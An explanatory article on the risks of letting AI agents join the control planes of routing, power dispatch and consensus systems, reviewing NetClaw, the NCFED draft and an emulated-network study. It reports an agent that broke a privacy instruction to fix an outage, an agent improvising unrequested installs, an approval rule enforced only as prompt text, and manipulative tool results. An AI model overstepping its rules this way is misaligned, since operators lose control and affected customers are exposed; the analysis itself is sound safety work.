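# Risks of making AI agents standing members of critical infrastructure control planes

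## What is a control plane, and what does it mean to be a member of one?

A control plane is the part of an infrastructure system in which participants exchange messages to decide where traffic, power or data goes. On the internet, the participants are routers that report to each other which destinations they can reach. Grid engineers rarely use the term, but power plants, batteries and control centres do much the same thing when they exchange measurements, offers and instructions. The groups of computers that keep a cloud provider's records consistent also work this way.

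For decades, the members of control planes have been conventional programs with fixed rules, which people set up and then leave running. AI agents now do some of the work around these systems, but in computer networks they mostly stay outside the control plane. An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *AI for Autonomous Networking* (Eckert and Clemm, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. It places today's language models in the software of network operations centres, where they analyse data and look for the causes of faults. It also reports that network operations experts have strong reservations about putting such models into the control plane itself.

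### The data, control and management planes

A video call between Lyon and Warsaw travels as a stream of packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. Perhaps a dozen routers pass each packet along. Each router only looks up the address in a table and sends the packet out of the port listed there. The part of the network that does this forwarding is called the data plane, or forwarding plane.

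A network's control plane is the exchange of messages and the calculations that routers use to choose paths for traffic. Suppose a digger cuts a cable in Germany during a video call. The routers at both ends of the cable detect the loss and notify the other routers, which recompute their tables. The picture freezes for a moment and comes back. Nobody has approved the new path, and quite possibly nobody at the provider has noticed the cut yet.

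The next morning an engineer logs in to one of the routers and changes a setting so that less traffic takes the detour. The login is part of the management plane, the channel people or programs use to configure the devices. This channel is separate from the messages the devices exchange.

In *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015) tried to define the difference between control and management. Control-plane updates happen roughly every few milliseconds, while management works over minutes, hours or days. The results of control are short-lived and don't need to survive a reboot, whereas a configuration does. Control has traditionally run on the devices themselves, throughout the network, while management has run in a central location.

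The distinction between the control plane and the management plane has blurred. In software-defined networking, a central controller computes the forwarding tables for many switches at once. The presence of a human doesn't mark the boundary either, since Haleplidis and colleagues observed in 2015 that algorithms were replacing most human intervention in management too. A program that configures routers is still on the management plane, but it joins the control plane when it takes part in the exchange between the devices.

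### Routing: shared maps and announcements

The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems. An autonomous system is classically defined as a set of routers under a single technical administration, such as those of one internet provider or one university. The protocols that run inside these networks differ from those that run between them.

Most large networks use a link-state protocol internally. The two common ones, OSPF (Open Shortest Path First) and IS-IS (Intermediate System to Intermediate System), work on the same principle, which *OSPF Version 2* (Moy, 1998) sets out. Each router writes a short description of which of its links work, which neighbours they lead to, and each link's "cost", a number the operator assigns. The router then floods this description, meaning that its neighbours pass it on to their neighbours until every router has a copy. All routers end up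 with an identical database, in effect a map of the network. Each runs the same algorithm on it to find the path with the lowest total cost from itself to everywhere else.

Suppose a network has four routers, A, B, C and D. A can reach D through B, over two links that cost 1 each, or through C, over two links that cost 2 each. The route through B costs 2 and the route through C costs 4, so A sends its traffic for D through B. Now B floods a new description in which its link to D costs 10. The route through B now costs A 11, so A switches to C. B also starts sending its own traffic for D through A and C, at a cost of 5. No step tests whether 10 is reasonable. OSPF authenticates its messages so that, as Moy puts it, only trusted routers can take part, but the other routers add a trusted router's description of its own links to their maps unchanged.

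Autonomous systems have no shared map of their networks. Their owners are often competitors and keep most of their internal layout to themselves. Instead, their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange which address blocks each network can reach and the chain of networks that traffic would cross on the way. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) is still the basic standard, though Rekhter, Li and colleagues (2026) are drafting a revision under the same title that would replace it. Both documents use the term "BGP speaker" for a router that implements BGP. More narrowly, a speaker is the software that sends and receives a protocol's messages, whether or not an AI model directs it.

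Two BGP speakers open a connection and send each other all the routes that their operators' policies allow. After that they send only changes. An update message announces a block or withdraws one, and each update sets off the same procedure in the speaker that receives it:

1. The speaker gives the new route a degree of preference, using rules that its operator wrote in advance.
2. For each block, it picks the route with the highest preference. If several tie, the one that crosses the fewest networks goes through first, and further tie-breakers follow.
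3. It announces its choices to its own neighbours, again within the operator's policy.

Step 3 is how routes spread from network to network. The standard assumes that a speaker announces only routes it uses itself, so once a network has accepted a route, it normally offers that route to others with its own number added to the chain. When a connection closes, or a speaker sends no messages for longer than an agreed time, the speaker at the other end deletes every route it received over that connection and recomputes its routes.

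A BGP speaker cannot tell from the protocol alone whether its neighbour's announcement is true, because BGP has no mechanism to validate a network's authority to announce an address block (Murphy, 2006, *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*). Cryptography on the connection can establish who sent a message, but a legitimate neighbour can still send believable false routes. Operators have since built checks on address ownership alongside BGP. The 2026 draft also includes a rule that routes from another network are not used until the operator has set an explicit import policy. That helps, but an import policy is a standing filter, so a route that passes it takes effect without anyone looking at it.

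### Why the most specific route wins

Routers direct traffic by blocks of addresses, which matters for what a single member can do. In the older and still very common version of the internet protocol, an address has 32 binary digits. A block is the set of all addresses that begin with the same digits, which are called its prefix. A "/24" block fixes the first 24 digits and leaves 8 free, so it contains 256 addresses. A "/19" block leaves 13 free, so it contains 8,192. A networking lecture from Rutgers University compares prefixes to zip codes because a router needs only one entry per block and can ignore the individual computers inside it.

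Address blocks can overlap, and when a destination matches more than one, the router uses the entry with the longest prefix. Cisco's *How forwarding decisions are made* describes a table that lists 192.168.32.0/19 through one gateway and 192.168.32.0/24 through another. A packet for 192.168.32.1 matches both entries, so the router uses the /24.

The rule exists to allow exceptions. A company that holds the /19 might connect an office through a different provider and announce that office's /24 separately. If it later withdraws the /24, traffic for the office falls back to the /19 route, which stayed in place throughout.

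The preferences in BGP's decision procedure only compare routes to the same block, so they never compare a /24 with the /19 that contains it. If a speaker accepts both as separate routes, it keeps both in its table and sends all traffic for the /24's 256 addresses along the /24 route, no matter how long that route's path is or how little the operator prefers the neighbour that announced it. The effect of an announcement therefore depends partly on how small a block the sender chose to announce.

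### Dispatch on the power grid

Dispatch is the continuous process of telling generators, batteries and flexible loads how much power to produce or use. It's continuous because a grid's wires store practically no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment.

When the two don't match, the difference comes out of the spinning mass of the generators. If consumers draw more than the plants produce, the machines slow down; if they draw less, the machines speed up. The frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, follows the speed of those machines. Right after a disturbance it changes at a rate of about

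df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the surplus or shortfall of power, S is the total capacity of the spinning machines, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotation could supply that capacity. Take a 50-hertz grid with an H of 5 seconds that suddenly loses plants worth 2% of S. The frequency starts to fall by 0.1 hertz per second, and keeps falling until something responds.

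Frequency is therefore a shared signal that any plant in the interconnected area can measure at its own terminals, without receiving a message. Many plants have a governor, a controller that raises output within seconds when frequency drops and lowers it when frequency rises. Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency somewhat off target.

A slower system called automatic generation control brings the grid's frequency back to its target. A control centre measures the frequency and the power flowing between its area and neighbouring ones, then uses these measurements to calculate how far its area is out of balance. Every few seconds it signals the participating plants to raise or lower their output. The plants report their actual output and how much room they have left, and the centre uses those figures to set the next signal.

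Market dispatch is slower still, running about every five minutes in the organised markets in the United States. Owners offer amounts of power at set prices, and the operator's software finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line. (In much of continental Europe, owners schedule their own plants from earlier trades, and the grid operator buys corrections.) Ignoring line limits, suppose demand is 900 megawatts. Plant A's owner offers 500 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, B's offers 300 at $40, and C's offers 400 at $70. The software takes all of A and B and 100 megawatts of C. If B's owner then cuts its offer to 100 megawatts, the software raises C's instruction to 300 megawatts in the next round. B's owner has tripled C's output by changing an offer to the operator, without sending C a message.

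Unlike routing, the grid has a centre through which most messages pass and a physical signal that no participant can fake for the others. But the centre still relies on what participants report, and the plants still follow the instructions it sends.

### Consensus among computers

Online services keep copies of important records on several machines, so that the records survive if one machine breaks. The copies are only useful if they agree, and keeping them in agreement is difficult. Suppose an account holds 100 euros, and two requests arrive almost together, one to withdraw 80 and one to withdraw 50. Whichever is processed first succeeds and the other fails. If two copies process the requests in different orders, one ends up with 20 euros and the other with 50.

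A consensus protocol is a procedure that lets several computers agree on one sequence of decisions even if some of them fail. Paxos and Raft are the best-known examples. Kubernetes, the widely used system that decides which machine in a data centre runs which program, normally keeps its records in a database that runs Raft, so much of cloud computing depends on small groups of computers that agree this way.

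The agreed sequence is a replicated log, a numbered list of requests that each member keeps a copy of. In Raft and similar designs, one member acts as leader. It receives the requests, gives each the next number and sends the entry to the other members, which store it and acknowledge it. Once a quorum, usually a majority of members, holds the entry, the leader treats it as final, and all members can apply it in order. In a group of five, a majority means the leader and two others. If the leader stops responding, the other members elect a new one, also by majority.

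The protocol requires majorities because any two of them overlap. In a group of five, any two sets of three share at least one member, since 3 + 3 is more than 5. So any three members that elect the next leader include at least one that holds every final entry, and the voting rules stop a candidate that lacks any of those entries from winning.

When a member of a quorum acknowledges an entry, it confirms only that it has stored the entry, not that the request was sensible. In Raft, a follower whose log conflicts with the leader's deletes the conflicting entries and copies the leader's. Ordinary protocols assume that a faulty member stops working. If a member instead keeps taking part but sends wrong or conflicting messages, computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, and tolerating it requires different protocols and larger groups.

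### Standing membership

A standing member of a control plane has a continuing place in its protocol, and the other participants accept and act on the member's messages without approving each one. Routers in an OSPF network, power plants under automatic generation control and computers in a Raft group are all standing members.

In the four-router example, an AI agent working for the provider might conclude that the link from B to D is about to fail and should carry less traffic. With an approved configuration change, the agent proposes setting the link's cost to 10, an engineer accepts the proposal, the management plane carries the setting to B, and B's own speaker floods the new description. If the agent were a standing member of the control plane, it would write the description itself, or direct the speaker that does, and the other routers would recompute their routes as soon as the message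 arrived.

The other routers receive the same message either way, but the engineer who accepts the agent's proposal approves only one change, whereas whoever admits the agent as a member approves in advance every message it will send until someone removes it. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, an operator may let an agent reconfigure B any number of times without approval for each change. That agent isn't a member, because the other routers still exchange messages with B's conventional speaker, but the operator no longer reviews changes individually before they are made.

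In all three systems, members act on each other's messages by default, though they do run checks. A BGP speaker discards a route whose chain of networks already includes its own, a market operator can reject an offer that exceeds the plant's capacity, and a Raft member ignores a leader that the group has since replaced. But people set these checks in advance, and the checks mostly concern the form of a message or the status of its sender. Usually only the sender can know whether B's link really deserves a cost of 10, or whether plant B has only 100 megawatts to sell.

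Some of this openness is an accident of history. Murphy notes that BGP's designers worked before the internet became contentious, and left out protections against deliberate and accidental errors. But most of it exists because a control plane is meant to respond without waiting for approval. The video call came back within moments because routers could act without approval, and when a grid's frequency is falling by a tenth of a hertz every second, there is no time for people to discuss a response.

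Default acceptance also makes some mistakes hard to reverse, at least in routing. Eckert and Clemm observe that routing protocols usually send their messages over the same connections they maintain. A wrong message can therefore cut the path the correction would need to take, unless the operator has a separate management network, as well-designed data centres typically do.

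## Has an AI agent ever been made a member?

Yes, but the only public examples in routing are from labs. In 2026 a few network engineers gave language-model agents control of software that exchanges real BGP and OSPF messages with other routers, and a group of researchers let agents make routing decisions in an emulated network. No operator appears to have published a case of such an agent helping to route traffic in a commercial network. Power markets already have automated members in production, but these are bidding programs, not language models. The closest example among consensus systems is an experimental blockchain.

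### An agent with its own BGP speaker

The best-documented attempts come from John Capobianco, a network engineer at the automation company Itential, who published two open-source projects. The first is a platform for building networks out of agents. Each agent runs in a Docker container, an isolated environment on an ordinary computer, and has its own Python implementation of OSPF, BGP and IS-IS. The project's front page, automateyournetwork's *Won't You Be My Neighbor*, calls the platform "production-ready" and advertises networks of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. The platform's ready-made templates have three to eight agents, and the page mentions no network that carries customers' traffic.

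The language model is optional in this platform. Without access keys for a model, the Python code still forms sessions with its neighbours and exchanges routes. If users connect a model, it receives the state of those sessions and the routing table, and they can ask it questions such as why a BGP session won't come up. The examples on the page are all questions of this kind. "Agent" here mostly means a conventional speaker with a model beside it that can explain what the speaker is doing.

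Capobianco's second project, NetClaw, gives the model more to do. It's built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run continuously and take instructions through chat services such as Slack. An early version worked from outside the routing protocols, on the management plane. It logged in to routers, read their state and pushed configurations. A later version added the BGP and OSPF speaker from the first project.

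NetClaw's *Protocol Participation* lists ten tools for this speaker. Six only read information, such as the current neighbours and routes. The other four announce a BGP route, withdraw one, change a route's preference, and change the OSPF cost of one of the speaker's links. A cost change of this kind made the other routers recompute their paths in the four-router example.

The model calls a tool with an address block, and the BGP speaker builds the message, sends it and keeps the session alive between calls. Nobody at the neighbouring router approves the route, so an agent that can use these tools is a standing member of any network that accepts its session.

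In *Building Convergence*, Byrn Baker, another network engineer, describes trying this in a lab. NetClaw's speaker opened a session with a route reflector, a router that passes the routes it learns on to other routers in its network, and received 14 routes. Baker then told the agent to announce a /24 block, and the agent found the new route in the tables of two other routers. After Baker told it to withdraw the route, the agent checked one router and found that the route was gone.

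Baker needed four sessions to get this working. In the first, the DeepSeek model that Baker was using installed a different BGP program, ExaBGP. In the second, it broke the configuration, and the third, as Baker puts it, "spiraled through Ansible templates" (Ansible is a tool for configuring many machines at once). In those three sessions, 60 to 74% of the agent's actions were improvised shell commands. In the fourth, Baker dictated the exact configuration, and 85% of the actions were calls to the intended tools. Baker also chose which route to announce and when. The demonstration shows that an agent can pass a route into a network through a protocol session, but it doesn't test whether a model can decide which routes to announce.

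The route reflector's import policy accepted any block the agent might announce and only set the route's preference to 50, below the usual 100. The lower preference offers no protection against a route for a smaller block, because routers choose the longest matching prefix regardless of preference, though this hardly matters in a lab.

### The approval rule is an instruction

NetClaw's *Protocol Participation* tells the model never to announce or withdraw a route without an approved change request in ServiceNow, a system many companies use to record and approve IT changes. NetClaw's *ServiceNow Change Workflow* extends this "Golden Rule" to every network change. Even an emergency change needs a request, and the agent has to notify a person immediately. The one exception for routing is a lab mode, which the operator turns on with a setting and is supposed to leave off in production.

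The published documentation describes nothing in the software that would stop the model if it ignored the rule. Both texts are "skills", which in NetClaw are text files that OpenClaw loads into the model's context when a session starts. The tool that announces routes requires only an address block, and optionally accepts a next hop, a path and a preference. It has no field for a change-request number, so the model can't pass an approval to the speaker, and NetClaw's documentation describes no way for the speaker to look one up itself.

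The security company Socket reached a similar view when it audited the skill on 11 May 2026. Socket wrote in *protocol-participation* (2026) that the safeguards appear "procedural rather than technically enforced", at least in the text of the skill. It gave the skill a warning because the skill lets an agent make live routing changes with real consequences.

The speaker's code could contain a check that the documentation doesn't mention. The code reads the lab-mode setting, since one of the tools reports it, so it would be easy to make it refuse to announce routes outside lab mode. But that would also block approved changes, unless the code queried ServiceNow to distinguish them from unapproved ones. Without a check in the code, the rule works only as long as the model follows it.

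### Pepelnjak's objection

In *On AI Agents Speaking BGP*, the networking consultant Ivan Pepelnjak makes a more basic complaint about a proof of concept, which he doesn't name. One part lets people ask questions about BGP in ordinary language, which Pepelnjak thinks makes sense. The other is a new BGP daemon (a background program) that its author described as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from loose instructions.

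Pepelnjak sees no reason for the second part to exist. Several good open-source BGP programs exist already, and internet exchange points, where many networks interconnect, depend on them. At least one, FRRouting, can already output its neighbours and routes in a format that other software reads easily. He would rather pair a well-maintained program like that with the language interface than "reinvent a rough approximation of a wheel". A reader who had used GoBGP, another such program, agreed in the comments that BGP isn't trivial to write from scratch.

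This criticism also applies to NetClaw, because its BGP speaker comes from Capobianco's own modules. Replacing the speaker with an established BGP program such as FRRouting would be fairly easy and would remove most of the risk of malformed messages and mishandled sessions. The model could still make FRRouting announce the wrong address block in a valid message.

### Federation between agents

By July 2026 three operators had connected their NetClaw agents to each other. *The NetClaw-to-NetClaw Federation Protocol (NCFED)* (Capobianco, Calcutti and Baker, 2026) describes the protocol they use. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and it states that it does not have IETF consensus.

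The three agents already exchanged routes over BGP. NCFED adds a second channel, on which an agent can find out what another operator's agent can do, call its tools or give it a task. An agent could therefore act on real equipment at the request of another operator's agent, so most of the draft is about who may ask for what.

Two agents can federate only if both operators consent. The operators first confirm each other's identity outside the protocol, for instance by exchanging the details directly, and then each records a grant. Either operator can later revoke the grant, which closes the channel. When an agent without a grant tries to connect, the other side must close the connection before login starts.

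An agent with a grant enters at one of two tiers:

- **Possession:** the agent has proved that it holds the cryptographic key that belongs to its identity. It can use all the protocol's functions, within the permissions that the other operator has set.
- **Self-asserted:** the agent has a grant but presents no certificate. It can show that it's online and exchange a description of its capabilities. It can't call tools, delegate tasks or chat.

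An operator can also switch to an "enforcing" mode that turns self-asserted agents away.

Even at the higher tier, the protocol blocks every tool call by default. The operator can allow calls peer by peer, and can attach conditions such as human approval, a budget or a rate limit. Agents must also treat anything a peer returns as untrusted, because a tool's result may contain text written to manipulate the model that reads it.

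NCFED tasks have no hop limit, so a task could circulate endlessly if agent A gave it to B, B passed it to C, and C passed it back to A. Internet packets avoid this with a counter that each router lowers by one, and a packet is discarded when its counter reaches zero. Capobianco and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and note that the loop can't occur yet because the current software doesn't let agents pass tasks on. For anyone who adds that function, the main text only recommends a counter. The appendix requires one, but it is due to be removed if the draft becomes a published standard.

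The BGP sessions between the agents are also less secure than the new channel. NCFED encrypts tool calls and tasks between operators by default, but routes are sent over ordinary unencrypted BGP, protected only by whatever tunnel carries them. The project's roadmap includes optional encryption for these sessions. An agent currently needs a key and explicit permission to call even a harmless tool at another operator, but the routes it announces are subject to whatever checks the BGP side has.

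A fault in an earlier build of the software left one side of a connection stuck at the self-asserted tier even though it had proved its identity. Agents at that tier can't report a new network address, a rule meant to limit what they can do. When one operator's tunnel address changed, its agent announced the new one about every 30 seconds, but the other agent kept refusing it. The direct BGP session between them stayed down until the developers fixed the bug.

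Capobianco and colleagues report that the three-operator mesh is live and in daily use, though they describe the participants as operators who each run a lab. The mesh uses the network numbers 65001, 65007 and 65099, which are reserved for private use, so these agents aren't taking part in the public internet's routing under those numbers. Itential, Capobianco's employer, calls NetClaw a "working demo", which seems accurate.

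### Agents that decide on routes

The engineers' demonstrations don't show whether models are good at routing decisions. Pereira, Sherry and Thaker tested this in an emulated network in *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (2026) and presented the results at the HotNets workshop in November. The title refers to a 2003 proposal for a layer of intelligent programs that would help run the internet across company boundaries. Engineers still phone each other to sort out many problems that involve more than one company.

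The researchers used Mininet, a program that creates a virtual network on one computer. Each host represented an organisation and had an agent as its administrator. Each agent had full control of its own host and knew its immediate neighbours, but could not see the whole network. The researchers gave each agent a short prompt with its organisation's goals and policies, without mentioning that anything might be wrong.

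The agents had three tools, which let them run a command on their host, send a neighbour a message in plain language, or wait for a message. They had to give a reason each time they used a tool. A run ended when no agent had anything left to do or the step budget ran out.

Pereira and colleagues ran five scenarios with four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5, and two smaller models with public weights, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B.

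| Scenario | Opus 4.7 | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall blocks a website | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Outdated address for the website | Correct | Correct | Correct | Blamed routing |
| Website's server overloaded | Correct | Correct | Saw an attack, disclosed private details | No diagnosis |
| Hijacked route | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
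| Choice between two providers | Used the contract well | Used the contract well | Good start, then an error | Switched arbitrarily |

The first three scenarios are about diagnosis. A student can't open the website of the ACM, a computing association, and asks a local agent why. The cause is somewhere along the path, so agents at the university, the internet provider and the ACM have to compare what they see. When the cause was the university's firewall or the provider's outdated address record, the agents that found it reported the problem but didn't fix it, because they judged that the change needed an administrator's approval.

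The overloaded server was a harder problem. A customer called EveLink was sending requests that were individually harmless but used up the server's capacity, and GLM misidentified them as an attack. The ACM's instructions forbade its agent to change the firewall, so the agent asked the internet provider for help instead. In doing so, it revealed EveLink's activity, which broke the ACM's instruction to keep such details private. EveLink's agent received the message and stopped the requests, which ended the outage, but the report to the student still blamed EveLink.

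That run is a good reason to care whether NetClaw's approval rule is enforced in code or only written as text. The agent had two written rules. Following one left it with a problem, and it broke the other to solve that problem. Even Opus, which kept the customer's name out of its report, described the cause as "external abuse", although the requests in the scenario were benign.

In the fourth scenario, which recreates a 2022 attack on Celer Bridge, the agents had to decide whether to accept a route. Celer Bridge is a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. A small hosting provider announced that it could reach a block of Amazon's addresses, and traffic for the service went to the attackers' servers. The announcement had passed the two usual checks of a route's origin, which use the Internet Routing Registry (databases in which networks register their routes) and RPKI (signed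 records of who may announce a block).

Qwen's agent saw that the route was valid under RPKI and installed it. With the other three models, the agent at the transit provider, the network asked to accept the route, rejected it because some of the registry entries were unverified and it was implausible that such a small company would connect directly to Amazon and carry its traffic. Amazon's agent also denied authorising the registry entry.

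This is the most promising result in the paper, because the agents used context that the origin checks ignore. But the last piece of evidence was available only because Amazon had an agent that answered honestly. The paper also doesn't report a comparison with an unusual but genuine route. A network that rejects every surprising announcement would have stopped the Celer Bridge attack, but it would also cut off some legitimate customers. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how well the agents could tell attacks from genuine routes.

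### Routing by contract

In the last scenario, Pereira and colleagues dropped BGP and let a small internet provider's agent choose where to send traffic. The agent could use a provider called Cheap, at $1 per megabit per second, or one called Expensive, at $5 with guaranteed low delay. It had instructions to minimise cost and could read both contracts.

The contract with Expensive used percentile billing. The provider measures traffic at regular intervals over 30 days, discards the busiest 10% of the measurements (72 hours' worth), and charges for the highest one that remains. A customer that uses Expensive for two hours a day uses it for 60 hours in the period, so all of those measurements are discarded, the highest one left is zero, and the customer pays nothing.

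The Opus and GPT agents both worked this out. They sent normal traffic through Cheap and moved the daily peaks, which lasted a few hours, to Expensive. After the seventh day, the researchers kept traffic high for several days in a row, which would have used up the 72 hours. Within a day or two, the agents moved the traffic back to Cheap.

GLM also began by sending only the peaks through Expensive. Once it considered the allowance used up, it decided to use Cheap permanently, even though the allowance renews each billing period. Qwen showed no sign of understanding the billing rule.

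A conventional optimisation program could do the same if someone wrote the billing rule into it, whereas the models got the rule from the contract.

The paper describes what happened with each model but gives no success rates over repeated runs, so it gives little evidence of how reliable any of them would be over months of operation. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about newer models. The experiments ran in simulated time, so they don't show whether a model could respond fast enough on a real network. Pereira and colleagues think using a large model for every device would be too slow and expensive at internet scale. They present the work as a thought experiment about what agents could do, and say researchers would first have to solve problems such as lying agents and leaks of private data.

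### Bidding software on power grids

Power markets have had automated members for years. The owner of a large battery earns money by charging it when power is cheap and discharging it when power is expensive. Prices change too often for a person to revise offers by hand, so many owners leave this to software. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, has traded the output of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia.

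A program like this forecasts prices, calculates a profitable schedule within the battery's limits, and submits offers. The market operator's software normally acts on valid offers without a person looking at them, so the program is a standing member.

It's less clear that such a program is an AI agent. Machine learning often supplies the price forecast, but a conventional optimisation usually picks the offer, within constraints that people have written down. The program can lose a lot of money on a bad forecast. It can't read a message and take up a new goal, as a language model might. (Many bidding programs in one market can also react to each other, which is a separate risk.)

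Language-model agents for power grids are mostly at the research stage. In a typical experiment, the model works on a simulated standard test grid. It runs a program to calculate the power flows, identifies an overloaded line, and proposes a remedy, such as opening a switch or reducing demand in part of the grid.

Utilities and grid operators report more modest uses. Pacific Gas and Electric introduced a language-model tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to search technical documents, and in 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot in which generative AI would analyse reports of equipment outages. These tools give information to people, who decide what to do. No utility appears to have reported a language model that submits offers or sends dispatch instructions on its own.

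### Consensus groups

There's also no well-documented case of an AI agent as a voting member of a Raft or Paxos group. It's hard to see why anyone would want that, since a follower's work is mechanical and a language model would only make it slower. Agents do help administer systems such as Kubernetes, but as clients. They submit requests, and conventional programs agree on the order.

There is more reason to make an AI agent a member of a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent owners maintain, and its validators are the computers that vote on what to add. Validators normally apply fixed rules, so they can't settle a question like whether a freelancer's work met the terms of a contract. GenLayer, a project that has run public test networks, tries to make this possible by connecting each validator to a language model. One validator proposes an answer, the others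 use their own models to judge whether it's acceptable, and the majority decides.

Here a model's judgement does become a vote that other members count without reviewing it. The model's role is still narrow because it only answers the question it is given, and conventional software handles the messages and the voting procedure.

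## What changes when the agent speaks the protocol instead of sending commands?

An agent that configures routers and an agent that belongs to the control plane can make the same decision. In the earlier network of four routers, B has raised the cost of its link to D from 1 to 10 because the link seemed likely to fail, so traffic from A and B to D now goes through C. A technician then replaces a faulty part, and an AI agent concludes that the link is sound and should cost 1 again.

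### The same decision made both ways

If the agent works through the management plane, the change typically takes four steps:

1. The agent proposes a new value for one line of B's configuration and gives its reasons.
2. An engineer compares the old and new configurations, perhaps tries the change on an emulated copy of the network, and accepts it.
3. B commits the change, which means that it puts the new setting into effect, and its speaker floods the new description.
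4. If something goes wrong, the engineer rolls B back to the old configuration. Many routers can also do this by themselves. The engineer commits the change on condition of confirming it within, say, ten minutes, and B restores the old setting if no confirmation arrives.

If the agent is a member, only the flooding in step 3 remains, and traffic for D soon moves back to the link from B to D. If the technician replaced the wrong part, that traffic now crosses a link that is about to fail.

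OSPF leaves the choice of link cost to the operator, through the management plane. Moy's standard requires only that the cost be greater than 0 and fit in its field. When an agent is a member of the control plane, it makes this choice inside the protocol speaker, past the point where anyone would have reviewed it.

### Changes without a reviewer

Review also limits how often a network changes. An engineer might approve a dozen cost changes a day, whereas OSPF lets a router issue a new description every 5 seconds, or 720 times an hour. Conventional routers rarely come near that rate, because they send a new description only when a link or setting changes or when the half-hourly refresh is due.

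A language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Du and Chan (2026) list this among the main differences from a conventional supervisory program in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems. Suppose an agent checks B's link every minute, and the evidence is so mixed that the agent chooses a cost of 1 nine times out of ten and a cost of 10 otherwise. It would then change the cost about 11 times an hour, and each change would move the traffic of two routers.

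*BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), the standard for routing between networks, warns that a network should not make "rapid, spontaneous changes to its choice of route", though it doesn't define "rapid". Other networks may penalise unstable routes, so an agent that keeps changing routes could make its own addresses harder to reach.

### What neighbours expect a member to do

A member's neighbours accept its messages by default, whatever kind of program wrote them. In a link-state network, they also depend on what the member does afterwards, because the routers choose consistent paths by all running the same algorithm on the same map of the network.

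Suppose B's description gives the link to D a metric of 1, but the agent at B doubts the link and forwards packets for D to A instead. A's map still shows the best route to D going through B, so A sends the packets back. Although every message B sent was true, the packets bounce between the two routers until their hop counters reach zero.

Even conventional routers can form loops when they choose routes by different rules. OSPF has a compatibility setting that affects how routers choose between some routes to outside destinations, and Moy advises operators to set it identically on every router to avoid this. An agent that picks paths by its own judgement, however good, has to advertise costs that lead the other routers to the same paths.

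### Silence counts as failure

Members of a control plane have to keep sending messages even when they have nothing to report. BGP speakers send keepalives, OSPF routers send hellos, and a Raft leader sends heartbeats. If these don't arrive in time, the other members treat the sender as failed and reorganise without it. An agent that only sends commands has no such deadline, because the routers keep running on the last configuration they received.

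Du and Chan put the time between a language model's decisions at seconds to minutes. The table compares the timers with two examples from that range, assuming the model has to produce every message itself.

| System | Regular signal | Time limit | Model takes 5 seconds | Model takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGP, suggested values | Keepalive every 30 s | 90 s | In time | In time, with little margin |
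| OSPF, typical local network | Hello every 10 s | 40 s | In time | Neighbours drop it |
| Generation control, North America | New measurements | 6 s between readings | Barely in time | About ten readings missed |
| Raft, as set in etcd | Heartbeat every 0.1 s | 1 s | Too late | Too late |

The BGP values come from Rekhter and the OSPF values from Moy. The 6-second limit comes from *Balancing Authority Control*, a standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids. It applies to how often a control centre collects data, not to how fast a power plant must respond. The last row gives the defaults of etcd, the database that Kubernetes normally uses. Descriptions of Raft often give an even shorter limit, between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds.

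"Seconds to minutes" is a broad range, and Du and Chan don't time particular models. They also class RT-2, a Google model that controls robots directly, as responding in less than a second. A small specialised model could probably meet the BGP and OSPF timers. An agent that runs several tools before answering would be at the slow end.

The consequences of missing a deadline differ between systems. Grid control is fairly forgiving, because large generators can't follow every signal anyway, and one late reading mostly makes the control less accurate. A slow member of a Raft group can harm all the others. wesleyac, in *How Raft Works*, describes a member whose delay is longer than the election timeout. It keeps starting elections, the working leader steps down each time, and the group can stall indefinitely. (Some implementations prevent most of this by making a member check whether it could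 win before it starts an election.)

Delays much shorter than a language model's already cause trouble. *Tune etcd timeouts*, a page in the documentation for the Cozystack cloud platform, describes groups whose members are in different data centres. With the default timers, the added delay between sites sets off false alarms. The records stay consistent, but the group stops accepting changes, sometimes so often that other parts of Kubernetes start to fail.

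The agent's operator doesn't fully control the deadline either, because two BGP speakers use the shorter of the hold times they propose. Rekhter and colleagues allow hold times as short as 3 seconds. The agent also has to keep processing incoming messages, because *Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4) Send Hold Timer*, a 2024 standard by Snijders, Cartwright-Cox and Qu, requires its neighbour to close the connection if it stops for too long.

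A model can meet every deadline and still send outdated information, because its answer reflects the data it had when it started. If it takes 40 seconds to decide about B's link, the link may have failed and recovered in the meantime.

### The cost of leaving

An operator can switch off an agent that only sends commands without disturbing traffic, but when an agent that speaks the protocol leaves, the other members react. Closing a BGP session removes all the routes learned over it, and a session that carries the whole internet's routes covers about a million address blocks. For each of those routes it was using, the neighbour has to look for a replacement and announce the result to its own neighbours. Much of this happens again in reverse when the agent comes back.

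It also matters how the member leaves. A contributor to a 2001 discussion on NANOG, the mailing list of North American network operators, explained that a normal shutdown withdraws routes immediately and that the timers are there for sudden failures. After a crash, neighbours can keep sending traffic to the missing router until the hold time runs out. Another contributor complained of losing more than 180 seconds of traffic this way. Nokia's *Keepalive message*, a router manual page, notes that routers often detect a failure sooner through other mechanisms. But those mechanisms generally test the connection between two machines, so they can miss an agent that has hung on a machine that still responds.

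When a router goes silent in OSPF, its neighbours wait about 40 seconds, then flood new descriptions that omit their links to it, and every router recomputes its paths. Moy warns that if a router restarts under a different identifier without first deleting its old descriptions, those descriptions can stay in the other routers' databases for up to an hour.

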